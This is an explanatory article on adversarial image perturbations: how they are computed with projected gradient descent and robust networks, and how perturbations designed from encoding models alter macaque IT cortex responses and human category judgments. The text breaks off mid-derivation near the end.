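# Image perturbations designed by neural networks that alter monkey and human vision

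## Adversarial perturbations, visual cortex and the size of an image change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to make a particular system misclassify the image. In the best-known example, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels the altered version "gibbon", although a person sees the same panda in both. Researchers first described the effect in artificial neural networks in 2013. Since 2018 they have also tested such perturbations on macaque monkeys, by recording from neurons in their brains, and on people, by asking them to categorize altered images.

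### Adversarial examples in networks

An image-recognition network passes a picture's pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels of a large set of photographs, very often ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 fine-grained categories.

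Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that trained networks classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a different, chosen label. For an image $x$, a network $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they sought the shortest perturbation $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it by numerical optimisation. The method worked on every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They made AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. If that figure is a root-mean-square, the measure they defined for their other experiments, it is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255.

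Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The networks were therefore vulnerable to changes in a few directions that random sampling almost never finds.

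Some of the perturbations also fooled a network they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers of different sizes and designed perturbations that fooled the larger one every time. The same perturbations fooled the smaller one on 20.3% of the digits, while stronger random noise fooled it on none. Perturbations designed for the smaller network fooled the larger one on only 6.6%. These results showed that not every perturbation exploits a quirk of a single network.

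Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel value changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the contributions add up and the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by one grey level shifts the sum as much as switching about 590 of them from zero to full brightness. If the changes have random signs instead, their contributions mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is then smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, about 388. The panda example used a one-step version of this idea and changed each value by about one grey level. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and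 colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists several later attempts at an explanation.

The clean image is the image before any change. The guide model is the network whose gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each pixel value) steer the design of the perturbation. A white-box attack is a test on a system to which the designer had full access, in practice the guide model. Transfer is the perturbation's effect on any other system. A targeted perturbation pushes the response toward a chosen outcome, such as "ostrich", whereas an untargeted one only pushes it away from the current answer. The budget is the largest perturbation the experimenter permits.

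Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network to give the correct label despite perturbations, which they kept updating to target the network as it learned. On handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of comparable size barely helped, with error rates of 86% and 90%. A network that has undergone adversarial training, usually with stronger attacks, is called robust, and one trained only on clean images is called standard. Robustness is a matter of degree. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained copies of ResNet50, a common architecture, at three perturbation budgets, and a sufficiently large targeted perturbation still changed the robust networks' output dramatically. Perturbations from robust guide models also affect people far more than those from standard ones.

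### Why people seemed immune

Szegedy and colleagues assumed that people were immune, writing that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Anyone could check this informally by looking at the pictures. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote that the accepted view was that these perturbations do not affect human perception, but that nobody had tested it thoroughly. The view also affected engineering. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported a general belief that artificial systems would become robust if they mimicked the representations in the primate brain.

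There were reasons for the belief besides introspection. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a perturbation that depends on fine detail at the edge of the picture cannot reach the brain. Elsayed and colleagues also pointed out that visual cortex has many more feedback than feedforward connections, while the networks they studied had no feedback. And people tolerate random changes well. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random perturbations leave human recognition intact up to a length of about 30, on a scale where two unrelated photographs are about 130 apart.

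That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, since networks tolerate random noise too. Their fragility is revealed by a search that uses full knowledge of their weights, and nobody has that knowledge of a brain. Guo and colleagues argued that neurophysiology experiments in general were unlikely to come near the worst case, because they could only try random directions in a space of so many dimensions. Experimenters can instead rely on transfer, in which they design the perturbation on a model and then show it to a monkey or a person. If the perturbation has no effect, the model may have been a poor guide, and if it has one, a better model might have produced a larger effect. These measurements therefore set a lower bound on how sensitive the brain is.

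*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Ford and others that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs will have adversarial examples if it sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varying inputs. People make such errors, so by this argument they should have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily from the same perturbations that fool networks.

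Whether adversarial examples can fool people also depends on the definition. If the term meant "an image that people see differently from the machine" or "an image with an invisible change", no image could be an adversarial example for people. Elsayed and colleagues rejected both definitions. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people gave the clean image, assuming that the perturbation was too small to change what the picture really shows. This rule is workable for faint changes but doubtful for large ones, because a picture of a cat with enough dog features added is arguably no longer a picture of a cat.

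### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Light from a picture falls on the retina, which samples the scene densely at the fovea, the centre of gaze, and sparsely toward the periphery. The signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). From V1, the ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects, runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons further along this stream respond best to more complex stimuli. According to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, neurons in V1 respond to simple oriented line segments, while neurons in the front part of IT cortex respond to whole objects or faces, with some tolerance for changes in position, size and orientation.

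This tolerance makes IT cortex useful for recognition. Two views of the same car may have less in common on the retina than a car and a table. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that the patterns of activity for different categories are separate enough in IT cortex that a simple weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates can often distinguish them. Guo and colleagues therefore loosely compare IT cortex to the layer of a network just before the final category scores. A tiny change to an image that disturbs IT cortex disturbs the signals the rest of the brain uses to identify what is there.

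Experimenters record from IT cortex with arrays of fine electrodes. In one monkey, Guo and colleagues used two Utah arrays, which are grids of needles 1.5 millimetres long, with 99 recording channels per array. Each electrode picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, from the cells around its tip. Separating one neuron's spikes from its neighbours' is difficult, so in most experiments researchers add them up and treat each electrode as one site. Cadieu and colleagues recorded 168 such sites in the IT cortex of two macaques, and could isolate only 40 neurons using conservative criteria.

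In a typical trial, the monkey keeps its gaze on a fixed point, an image appears for 100 milliseconds, and the experimenters count the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after its onset. Counts vary between presentations of the same image, so Cadieu and colleagues showed each image 47 times and averaged the counts. The sites that Guo and colleagues tested fired at about 216 spikes per second for the image categories that drove them most strongly.

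Responses in a monkey's visual cortex are measured in spikes per second, while the units of an artificial network produce numbers on an arbitrary scale. To compare the two, Guo and colleagues divided the response change that a perturbation causes by the standard deviation of the same site's or unit's responses to many clean images. A value of 1 for this ratio, the normalized sensitivity, means that the perturbation changes the response by as much as responses typically vary from one ordinary photograph to another.

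To design a perturbation for a site, experimenters first need a model of that site. They show a trained network the same pictures the monkey saw, read out the activity in one of its later layers, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of this activity matches the recorded responses. The network and the fitted weights together form an encoding model, which predicts the site's response to any image, including images the monkey has never seen. It can serve as a guide model because the gradient of its prediction can be computed with respect to the image's pixels.

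The predictions are far from perfect. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) fitted a 101-layer network to 22 neurons in a face-selective part of one monkey's IT cortex, using about 1,000 pictures. They report that it explained about 40% of the variance in responses to unseen pictures, with an average correlation of 0.4. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a correlation of 0.4 would ordinarily mean 16% of the variance. The researchers also found that encoding models fitted only to clean images did not generalise to their manipulated images, so a model that scores well on ordinary photographs may not predict what a perturbation does.

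### Measuring the size of a change

Laboratories state their budgets in three different units. All three start from the same list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $N = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, for the red, green and blue at each pixel. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, and let $\delta_i$ be the change in the $i$-th value. The $l_2$ length of the perturbation is then

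$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

This is ordinary straight-line distance, but in 150,528 dimensions instead of two or three. The largest possible change, from an all-black image to an all-white one, has length $\sqrt{N} \approx 388$.

The per-pixel limit, or $l_\infty$ limit, caps the largest single change, for instance at 16 grey levels out of 255. It places no restriction on how many values may change by that much. Mean squared error is the average of the squared changes, normally in grey levels:

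$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (255\,\delta_i)^2.$$

The root-mean-square change is the square root of the mean squared error. It is the easiest of these quantities to picture because it gives the typical change per value in grey levels. It equals $255\,\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{N}$, so an $l_2$ length of 10 corresponds to 6.6 grey levels. A per-pixel limit of $k$ levels limits the $l_2$ length to $k\sqrt{N}/255$, which a perturbation reaches only if every value changes by $k$ levels.

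The table puts the budgets of the main experiments on one scale, for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Size as stated | $l_2$ length | Root-mean-square change (grey levels of 255) | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ of 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues tested on IT sites |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.1 | Reference point |
| $l_2$ of 3 | 3 | 2.0 | Common training budget for robust networks |
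| Per-pixel limit of 2 levels | at most 3.0 | at most 2 | Smallest limit in Veerabadran and colleagues |
| $l_2$ of 10 | 10 | 6.6 | Upper end of the range in Guo and colleagues |
| Mean squared error of 200 | about 21 | 14 | Smallest change in Yuan and colleagues |
| Per-pixel limit of 16 levels | at most 24 | at most 16 | Largest limit for extended viewing in Veerabadran and colleagues |
| $l_2$ of 30 | 30 | 20 | Edge of human tolerance for random changes, in Gaziv and colleagues |
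| Mean squared error of 800 | about 43 | 28 | Largest change in Yuan and colleagues |
| Per-pixel limit of 32 levels | at most 49 | at most 32 | Main condition in Elsayed and colleagues |
| Two ImageNet photographs | about 130 | 85 | Typical distance, in Gaziv and colleagues |
| Black image to white image | 388 | 255 | Longest possible change |

Some of these lengths are conversions, because not every laboratory used images of this format. An $l_2$ length grows with the number of values in the image even when the change to each value stays the same. Yuan and colleagues used images with a single grey channel, for which their formula gives lengths of about 12 to 25. The range of 21 to 43 applies to the same images with three equal colour channels. Veerabadran and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels in most experiments and 384 by 384 in one, so a limit of 16 levels allowed lengths of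 up to 28 and 42 respectively.

Perturbations of equal length can differ in visibility. Guo and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked whether the two were identical. When a perturbation with an $l_2$ length of 1 was spread over the whole picture, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of similar length, but it leaves a bright dot on a plain dark background. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images carrying a perturbation with images carrying its mirror image, which has the same length and the same largest change. People saw more distortion in the images with the original perturbation.

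Researchers disagree about how large an image change must be to be visible. Yuan and colleagues call a mean squared error of 200 barely perceptible, while Guo and colleagues describe all errors from 200 to 800 as clearly visible.

When perturbations are large, their length also does not indicate whether they change what an image shows. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others showing that above an $l_2$ length of about 20, an experimenter can change what people see by pasting in another object, without using a model of vision. A length of 20 is enough to replace a patch of roughly 35 by 35 pixels if the new values differ from the old ones by a third of the brightness range. By contrast, Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations at a limit of 32 levels, with lengths of up to 49, left the category unchanged for a person with unlimited time to look.

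## How a model is used to design a perturbation

The method grew out of attempts to synthesise whole images that control neurons' activity. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a neural network to create pictures that pushed chosen sites in area V4 of the macaque brain beyond their natural firing rates. In a second test, described by Yuan and colleagues, the goal was to excite one site strongly without activating the others recorded alongside it. Control was imperfect but better than any achieved before.

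Guo and colleagues point out that such work had an effectively unlimited budget, so the final picture could look like anything. With a small budget, the experimenter starts from a photograph, has to stay close to it, and measures the difference between the responses to the two versions. The model then has to capture how a site's response changes when the pixels of that photograph change slightly, whereas to find an exciting picture it has to capture which broad patterns the site responds to.

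### Fitting a model to recorded responses

An encoding model predicts a site's response from a weighted sum of the activity in a late layer of a pretrained network, where each feature has one value for each position in the picture. The layer of ResNet50 that Guo and colleagues used has 2,048 features at 7 by 7 positions, or 100,352 values per picture. A separate weight for each value would be far too many to fit from a few thousand pictures. Both they and Yuan and colleagues therefore split the weights into one set for positions and one for features. In its simplest form, the predicted response of site $i$ to image $x$ is

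$$f_i(x) = b_i + \sum_{p}\sum_{c} s_{ip}\,v_{ic}\,h_{pc}(x).$$

Here $h_{pc}(x)$ is the activity of feature $c$ at position $p$, $s_{ip}$ is site $i$'s weight for that position, $v_{ic}$ is its weight for that feature, and $b_i$ is a constant. For ResNet50, this leaves 2,097 weights per site.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes the fitting in most detail. The researchers showed monkeys 10,000 to 11,000 ImageNet photographs, twice each, and set aside 1,000 more to check the fit. Starting from random weights, an optimiser reduced the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded responses, with penalties that kept most weights small or at zero. It also adjusted the pretrained network, at a tenth of the rate, which made little difference. On the photographs set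 aside, the six fitted models had average accuracies from 0.65 to 0.79 after correction for noise in the recordings, where 1 would be perfect.

An experimenter who wants to change what people report can skip the recordings and use the network's category output, though some categories may have to be added. ImageNet has no categories for human or monkey faces, so Yuan and colleagues collected about a thousand images of the two and trained their networks further.

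### Stating the goal

The next step is to write the desired outcome as a single number $J$ that the computer can increase. In the table, $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ is the list of each site's predicted response, and $z_c$ is a network's score for category $c$.

| Goal | Quantity $J$ to increase |
|---|---|
| Raise the response of site $i$ | $f_i(x+\delta)$ |
| Lower the response of site $i$ | $-f_i(x+\delta)$ |
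| Match a population pattern $q$ | $-\lVert f(x+\delta)-q\rVert_2^2$ |
| Raise the score of category $c$ | $z_c(x+\delta)$ |
| Lower the score of the present category $y$ | $-z_y(x+\delta)$ |
| Raise category $c$ in $K$ networks at once | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_c^{(k)}(x+\delta)$ |

Guo and colleagues used numerical targets for the first two goals. They designed one perturbation to bring a site's predicted response as close as possible to 1,000 and another to bring it as close as possible to −1,000, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect. Neither target can be reached, so the procedure raises or lowers the predicted response as far as it can. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, and Gaziv and colleagues found in preliminary work that attempts to lower responses usually had weaker effects than attempts to raise them.

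For the pattern goal, Yuan and colleagues set $q$ to the average recorded response to pictures of the target category, such as monkey faces. Real monkey faces produce this pattern, whereas strong excitation of one neuron may not correspond to anything a monkey ever sees. A related goal is to raise responses at chosen sites, with a penalty for changes at the others.

The approach in the last row of the table relies on perturbations transferring from the networks to a system that nobody can inspect. A perturbation that raises the same score in many networks is more likely to transfer, because it is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Yuan and colleagues used 14 networks from five families of architecture.

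### Following the gradient within the budget

The usual search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). The computer works out how $J$ would change with each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that increases $J$ fastest, and shortens the perturbation if it has become too long. (The name says "descent" because programmers usually minimise $-J$.) For a budget stated as an $l_2$ length, the update is

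$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta J(x+\delta_t).$$

- $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps.
- $g_t$ is the gradient, a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value. Dividing it by its length keeps only its direction.
- $\alpha$ is the length of a step.
- $\varepsilon$ is the budget.
- $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. It leaves a perturbation alone if its length is at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise scales it down to exactly $\varepsilon$.

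The program also has to keep every pixel value of the perturbed image between 0 and 1.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that limits how much each pixel can change. Each step moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope, and the projection cuts off any change beyond the limit. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single such step from the clean image.

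For IT sites, Guo and colleagues took 100 steps, each a third of the budget long, from a random starting point. A few steps in one direction use up the budget, so the later steps mostly turn the perturbation toward better directions without changing its length.

Such a search can get stuck at a local peak, where every small step lowers $J$ although a higher peak exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final values of $J$ clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. They concluded that other methods that use only gradients were unlikely to do much better, but that rare, higher peaks might exist.

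The search sometimes fails, even on the guide model. Yuan and colleagues started from brown noise, a cloudy random texture, and tried to make their networks classify it as a human face. To succeed in half the cases, they had to change the noise by a mean squared error of about 5,310. Replacing the noise with the nearest photograph of a face would have taken only about 1,880, so the search had missed a much smaller change. Their criterion was strict, since "human face" had to outscore all the original 1,000 categories, but the photograph would have met it.

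When the guide model is a standard network, the search also tends to fill the picture with fine-grained noise. Yuan and colleagues discouraged this by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and shifting the picture randomly at every step. Guo and colleagues used a robust network and needed no such measures. They suggest this is one reason they could control neurons with much smaller changes.

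Robust networks are themselves a product of PGD. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part searches the set $S$ of permitted perturbations for the one that gives the largest error $L$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make that worst error small on average. In practice, the computer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then trains the network on the perturbed images.

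### Why random changes miss the effect

The argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made about weighted sums also applies to neurons and to budgets stated as an $l_2$ length. Take an imaginary site whose response is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights $w$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes its response by

$$w\cdot\delta = \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. For a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, the best choice is parallel to $w$ and changes the response by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. The gradient of this site is $w$ itself, so PGD finds the answer at once.

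A random perturbation of the same length is almost always nearly perpendicular to $w$. In $N$ dimensions the typical size of $\cos\phi$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for 150,528 pixel values is again 1/388. If the best perturbation of length 1 adds 100 spikes per second, a random one typically changes the rate by 0.26 spikes per second. When spikes are counted for 100 milliseconds, that is a difference of about one spike in every 39 presentations. Even the best of a million random perturbations would add only about 1.3 spikes per second. To match the designed perturbation, a typical random one would need a length of 388, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

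An inaccurate model can still be useful, for the same reason. If the fitted weights point in a direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.1, the perturbation achieves a tenth of the possible effect. In this example, that is 10 spikes per second, still 39 times the typical effect of random noise. This geometry is why, as Guo and colleagues point out, experiments with random perturbations could not come near the worst case.

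Real IT sites are not linear. If a site were linear, the same perturbation would work on every photograph. Gaziv and colleagues searched their model for one fixed perturbation that would steer a population on any photograph, but the predicted effect was generally zero. Perturbations designed separately for each photograph had large predicted effects. The gradient depends on the picture, so PGD recalculates it at every step.

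### Showing the images and retraining the model

Guo and colleagues shuffled all clean and perturbed images together over sessions of about five hours, so the two versions of a photograph appeared 25 minutes apart on average. If the monkey always saw a clean photograph just before its perturbed version, the second response might differ only because neurons adapt to a repeated picture. Shuffling also keeps slow changes, such as the animal getting tired, from favouring either kind of image.

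Spike counts are noisy, so two measurements of the same response almost never agree exactly, and the average size of the difference would be above zero even if the perturbation did nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive when it went in the direction the model had predicted and as negative when it went the other way. Noise then averages to zero, and whenever the model predicts the wrong direction, the perturbation looks weaker than it was.

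In a closed loop, the experimenters use each day's recordings to improve the model that designs the next day's images. Guo and colleagues began with random output weights, so the model's outputs did not correspond to real neural sites when it designed the first perturbations. After the session, they trained the whole model on the responses to the clean and perturbed images. They then took a new batch of photographs, designed new perturbations with the updated model, and recorded again, for six days in all. The perturbations became more effective as the model improved.

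The loop resembles adversarial training, with the monkey's responses in place of the labels. When the model predicts a large change and the site barely responds, retraining weakens the features behind the false prediction, so the next search has to rely on other features. The daily gains do not show how much this correction helped, because the amount of data also grew, from about 20,000 samples on the second day to 100,000 on the sixth.

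Gaziv and colleagues used a much shorter cycle. They recorded responses to clean photographs on one day, fitted the model overnight, and tested perturbations of new photographs the next day. However, this cycle does not use responses to perturbed images to correct the model's errors.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether the design of a perturbation matters, researchers can compare it with Gaussian noise of the same length, since any change of that size might alter the response as much. Guo and colleagues found that the noise changed IT responses much less than their designed perturbations did, even though the measure they used for the noise could only exaggerate its effect.

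Blurring tests for loss of image quality. This loss is a particular concern when there are only two possible answers, because a degraded picture of one category may be classified as the other by default. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on neurons' responses to clean human and monkey faces, then used it to judge whether altered monkey faces produced human-like activity. Many designed images passed, but so did many that were merely degraded, so the team concluded that it could not interpret the neural results for monkey-to-human changes.

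A stricter control is to turn the designed perturbation upside down before adding it to the upright photograph. The perturbation keeps its length, contrast and texture, apart from a few pixel values that hit the limits of the range, but is no longer aligned with the picture. If the upright version works and the flipped one does not, the effect depends on where the changes fall. If the flipped version works, the result is harder to interpret. When Yuan and colleagues changed human faces toward monkey faces, most flipped perturbations had success rates of 4% or less. The exception was CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one category into another, whose flipped perturbations succeeded 16% of the time. The researchers suspected that these still contained recognisable parts of a monkey face.

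Interpolation toward another image addresses a different worry, that the model has only found a roundabout way of pasting in the target. The experimenter blends the clean image with a real picture $x'$ of the target category,

$$x_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda x',$$

and chooses $\lambda$ so that the change has the same length as the designed perturbation. At $\lambda=1$ the blend simply is the other picture, so success is certain if the budget is large enough. A designed perturbation has to beat the blend at equal length before its success says anything about the model. It did so when Yuan and colleagues asked people to judge human faces altered toward monkey faces. When they turned brown noise into faces, simple blending worked better than the model.

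### When the model is wrong

PGD increases the model's predicted response, so errors in the model also shape the perturbation. In the linear example, suppose the fitted weights are the true weights plus an error of equal length at right angles to them. A perturbation of length 1 designed with the true weights would add 100 spikes per second. One designed with the fitted weights adds only 71, although the model predicts 141. If the error involves patterns that rarely occur in photographs, it has little effect on predictions for clean images and may go unnoticed. PGD will still use those patterns, because neither the goal nor the budget excludes them.

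Yuan and colleagues fitted encoding models to clean images, and the models failed on perturbed ones. Models fitted to one category of clean images did about as badly when tested on another. The result held for eight networks, including recent ones and two designed to resemble the brain. These models therefore seem to extrapolate badly to any unfamiliar kind of image, including perturbed ones.

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, the model ranked the goals by difficulty fairly well but overestimated how far the responses would move. They suggest this may be because each animal's brain has peculiarities no single network can capture, because the network is a wrong model of the ventral stream, or because the output layer is badly fitted. To test the last explanation alone, they built a simulated monkey from units of the guide network, so that only a poor fit could cause errors. Even when they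 fitted the model with as many photographs as ImageNet contains, the ratio of wanted to unwanted changes was five times lower than the model predicted.

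## Why the choice of network decides whether a perturbation works on a brain

Two encoding models can predict a site's responses to photographs equally well and still differ greatly in how well their perturbations control those responses. In the macaque experiments, the clearest difference has been between standard and robust guide models. Robust models are trained adversarially, which changes their gradients, and those gradients determine the perturbation.

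### What adversarial training does to the gradient

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, makes the worst error within a budget small on average. For a small budget $\varepsilon$, the error $L$ is almost linear in the perturbation $\delta$, so the worst perturbation points along the gradient:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\; L(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert_2 .$$

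Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the gradient. The network keeps a large gradient only where the reduction in errors outweighs the penalty. This approximation fails when larger perturbations are allowed.

Suppose the average images of two categories lie a distance $d$ apart along some direction in pixel space. A perturbation slightly longer than $d/2$ along that direction can move an average image past the midpoint, so a network that relies on this direction alone misclassifies it. A network trained to resist perturbations of length up to 2 therefore has little to gain from relying on directions with $d$ below 4. A faint pattern spread across the picture may fall below that limit, whereas replacing part of an object can take a much longer perturbation.

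Robust and standard networks produce visibly different perturbations. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) designed image changes for models of regions in the human brain. When they used a robust ResNet50 to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, the pictures became more face-like. When they raised the predicted response of a region that responds more to scenes, people in the pictures turned into parts of the background. Standard models reached the same predicted change with much smaller perturbations, which looked like noise.

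### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an influential account of this difference in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that standard networks are vulnerable because they learn real regularities in photographs that happen to be easy to reverse. Take two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let a feature be any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. The feature is useful if

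$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0,$$

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, while adversarial training removes the reward for using fragile ones.

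To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images toward randomly chosen categories, relabelled each image to match, and trained a new network on them. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the network still classified clean, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. Since the perturbations were the only link between the images and their new labels, they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

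This account explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features. It also explains why robust networks tend to lose some accuracy on clean images, since they discard useful information. It does not explain why the features that robust networks keep should resemble those that IT cortex uses, since a brain could rely on fragile features of its own. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the set $S$ of permitted perturbations, which the engineer chooses, so a feature can be robust at a budget of 1 and fragile at 3.

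McNeal and Ratan Murty's results fit the account less well. Perturbations of length 5 designed on one standard brain model had little effect on the others. If the models shared their fragile features, more of the effect should have carried over. But the test used a single gradient step and targeted predicted brain responses, so it does not rule out shared features in the networks' category outputs.

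### How Guo and colleagues chose their network

Before their six-day experiment, Guo and colleagues used three scores to choose a training budget for their ResNet50 and a layer from which to predict IT responses.

The first was representational similarity, measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as similar. Let $X$ hold the responses of a layer's units to a set of images and $Y$ those of the IT sites, with each column's mean removed. In its linear form,

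$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not require any unit to match a particular site. The second criterion was how well a weighted sum of the layer's activity predicted responses to images left out of the fit. For both, the researchers used separate recordings with 12,000 ImageNet photographs.

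For the third criterion, the researchers designed perturbations to change the activity of a model layer and measured how well these transferred to IT cortex. They fitted no weights between the layer and the monkey's IT sites, so a flexible fit could not hide a mismatch between the two.

All three criteria selected the same candidate, a ResNet50 trained at a budget of 2 and read out at "layer 4.0", the first block of its last stage. The transfer test appeared to separate the candidates best. Guo and colleagues also noticed that the layer most similar to IT cortex was generally deeper in networks trained at larger budgets. Comparing networks at one fixed layer could therefore favour a training budget only because that layer happened to be the most similar to IT cortex at that budget.

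### Equal prediction, unequal control

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet50 with a robust one. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT cortex in two macaques and fitted both models to each recording site's responses to 800 photographs. The two models predicted many sites' responses to other photographs almost equally well.

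For each of the five most reliable sites, the researchers then used each model to make 11 versions of each of 10 photographs. The model predicted that the versions would move the site's response in equal steps, from below its response to the original photograph to above it. The researchers showed the monkey the resulting 110 images per site and model the next day.

If a model describes a site correctly, the measured responses should rise along with the predicted ones. The correlation between the two averaged 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. These correlations measure how consistently the responses followed the predictions, not how many spikes per second the images added. Because spike counts are noisy, a weak effect lowers the correlation even when it goes in the predicted direction.

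Prince and colleagues also made "controversial" images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reported that the neurons fired less to images designed to raise the standard model's prediction and lower the robust model's, and more to images designed to do the reverse. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, report that the robust model strengthened contours in the pictures, such as face-like curves, while the standard model mostly altered textures such as fur.

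Ten sites in face-selective cortex are a narrow basis for a general claim. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported a larger test with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from V3 (an earlier visual area), V4 and IT cortex. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, with AlexNet an exception. Perturbations designed with adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers (networks built on attention instead of convolution) consistently changed neural responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. The advantage of adversarial training therefore extends beyond ResNet50.

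### Why a good predictor can steer badly

An encoding model's errors can go unnoticed when they involve patterns that photographs rarely contain. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how such errors arise. Photographs vary a lot in their coarse patterns but very little in their finest detail, so fitting a model to them barely constrains the weights it gives to fine detail.

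Suppose a site's true response is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ and the fitted weights are $\hat w$. If photographs have variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, the average squared error of prediction is

$$\sum_k \lambda_k(\hat w_k-w_k)^2 ,$$

while a perturbation of length 1 along the fitted weights changes the true response by

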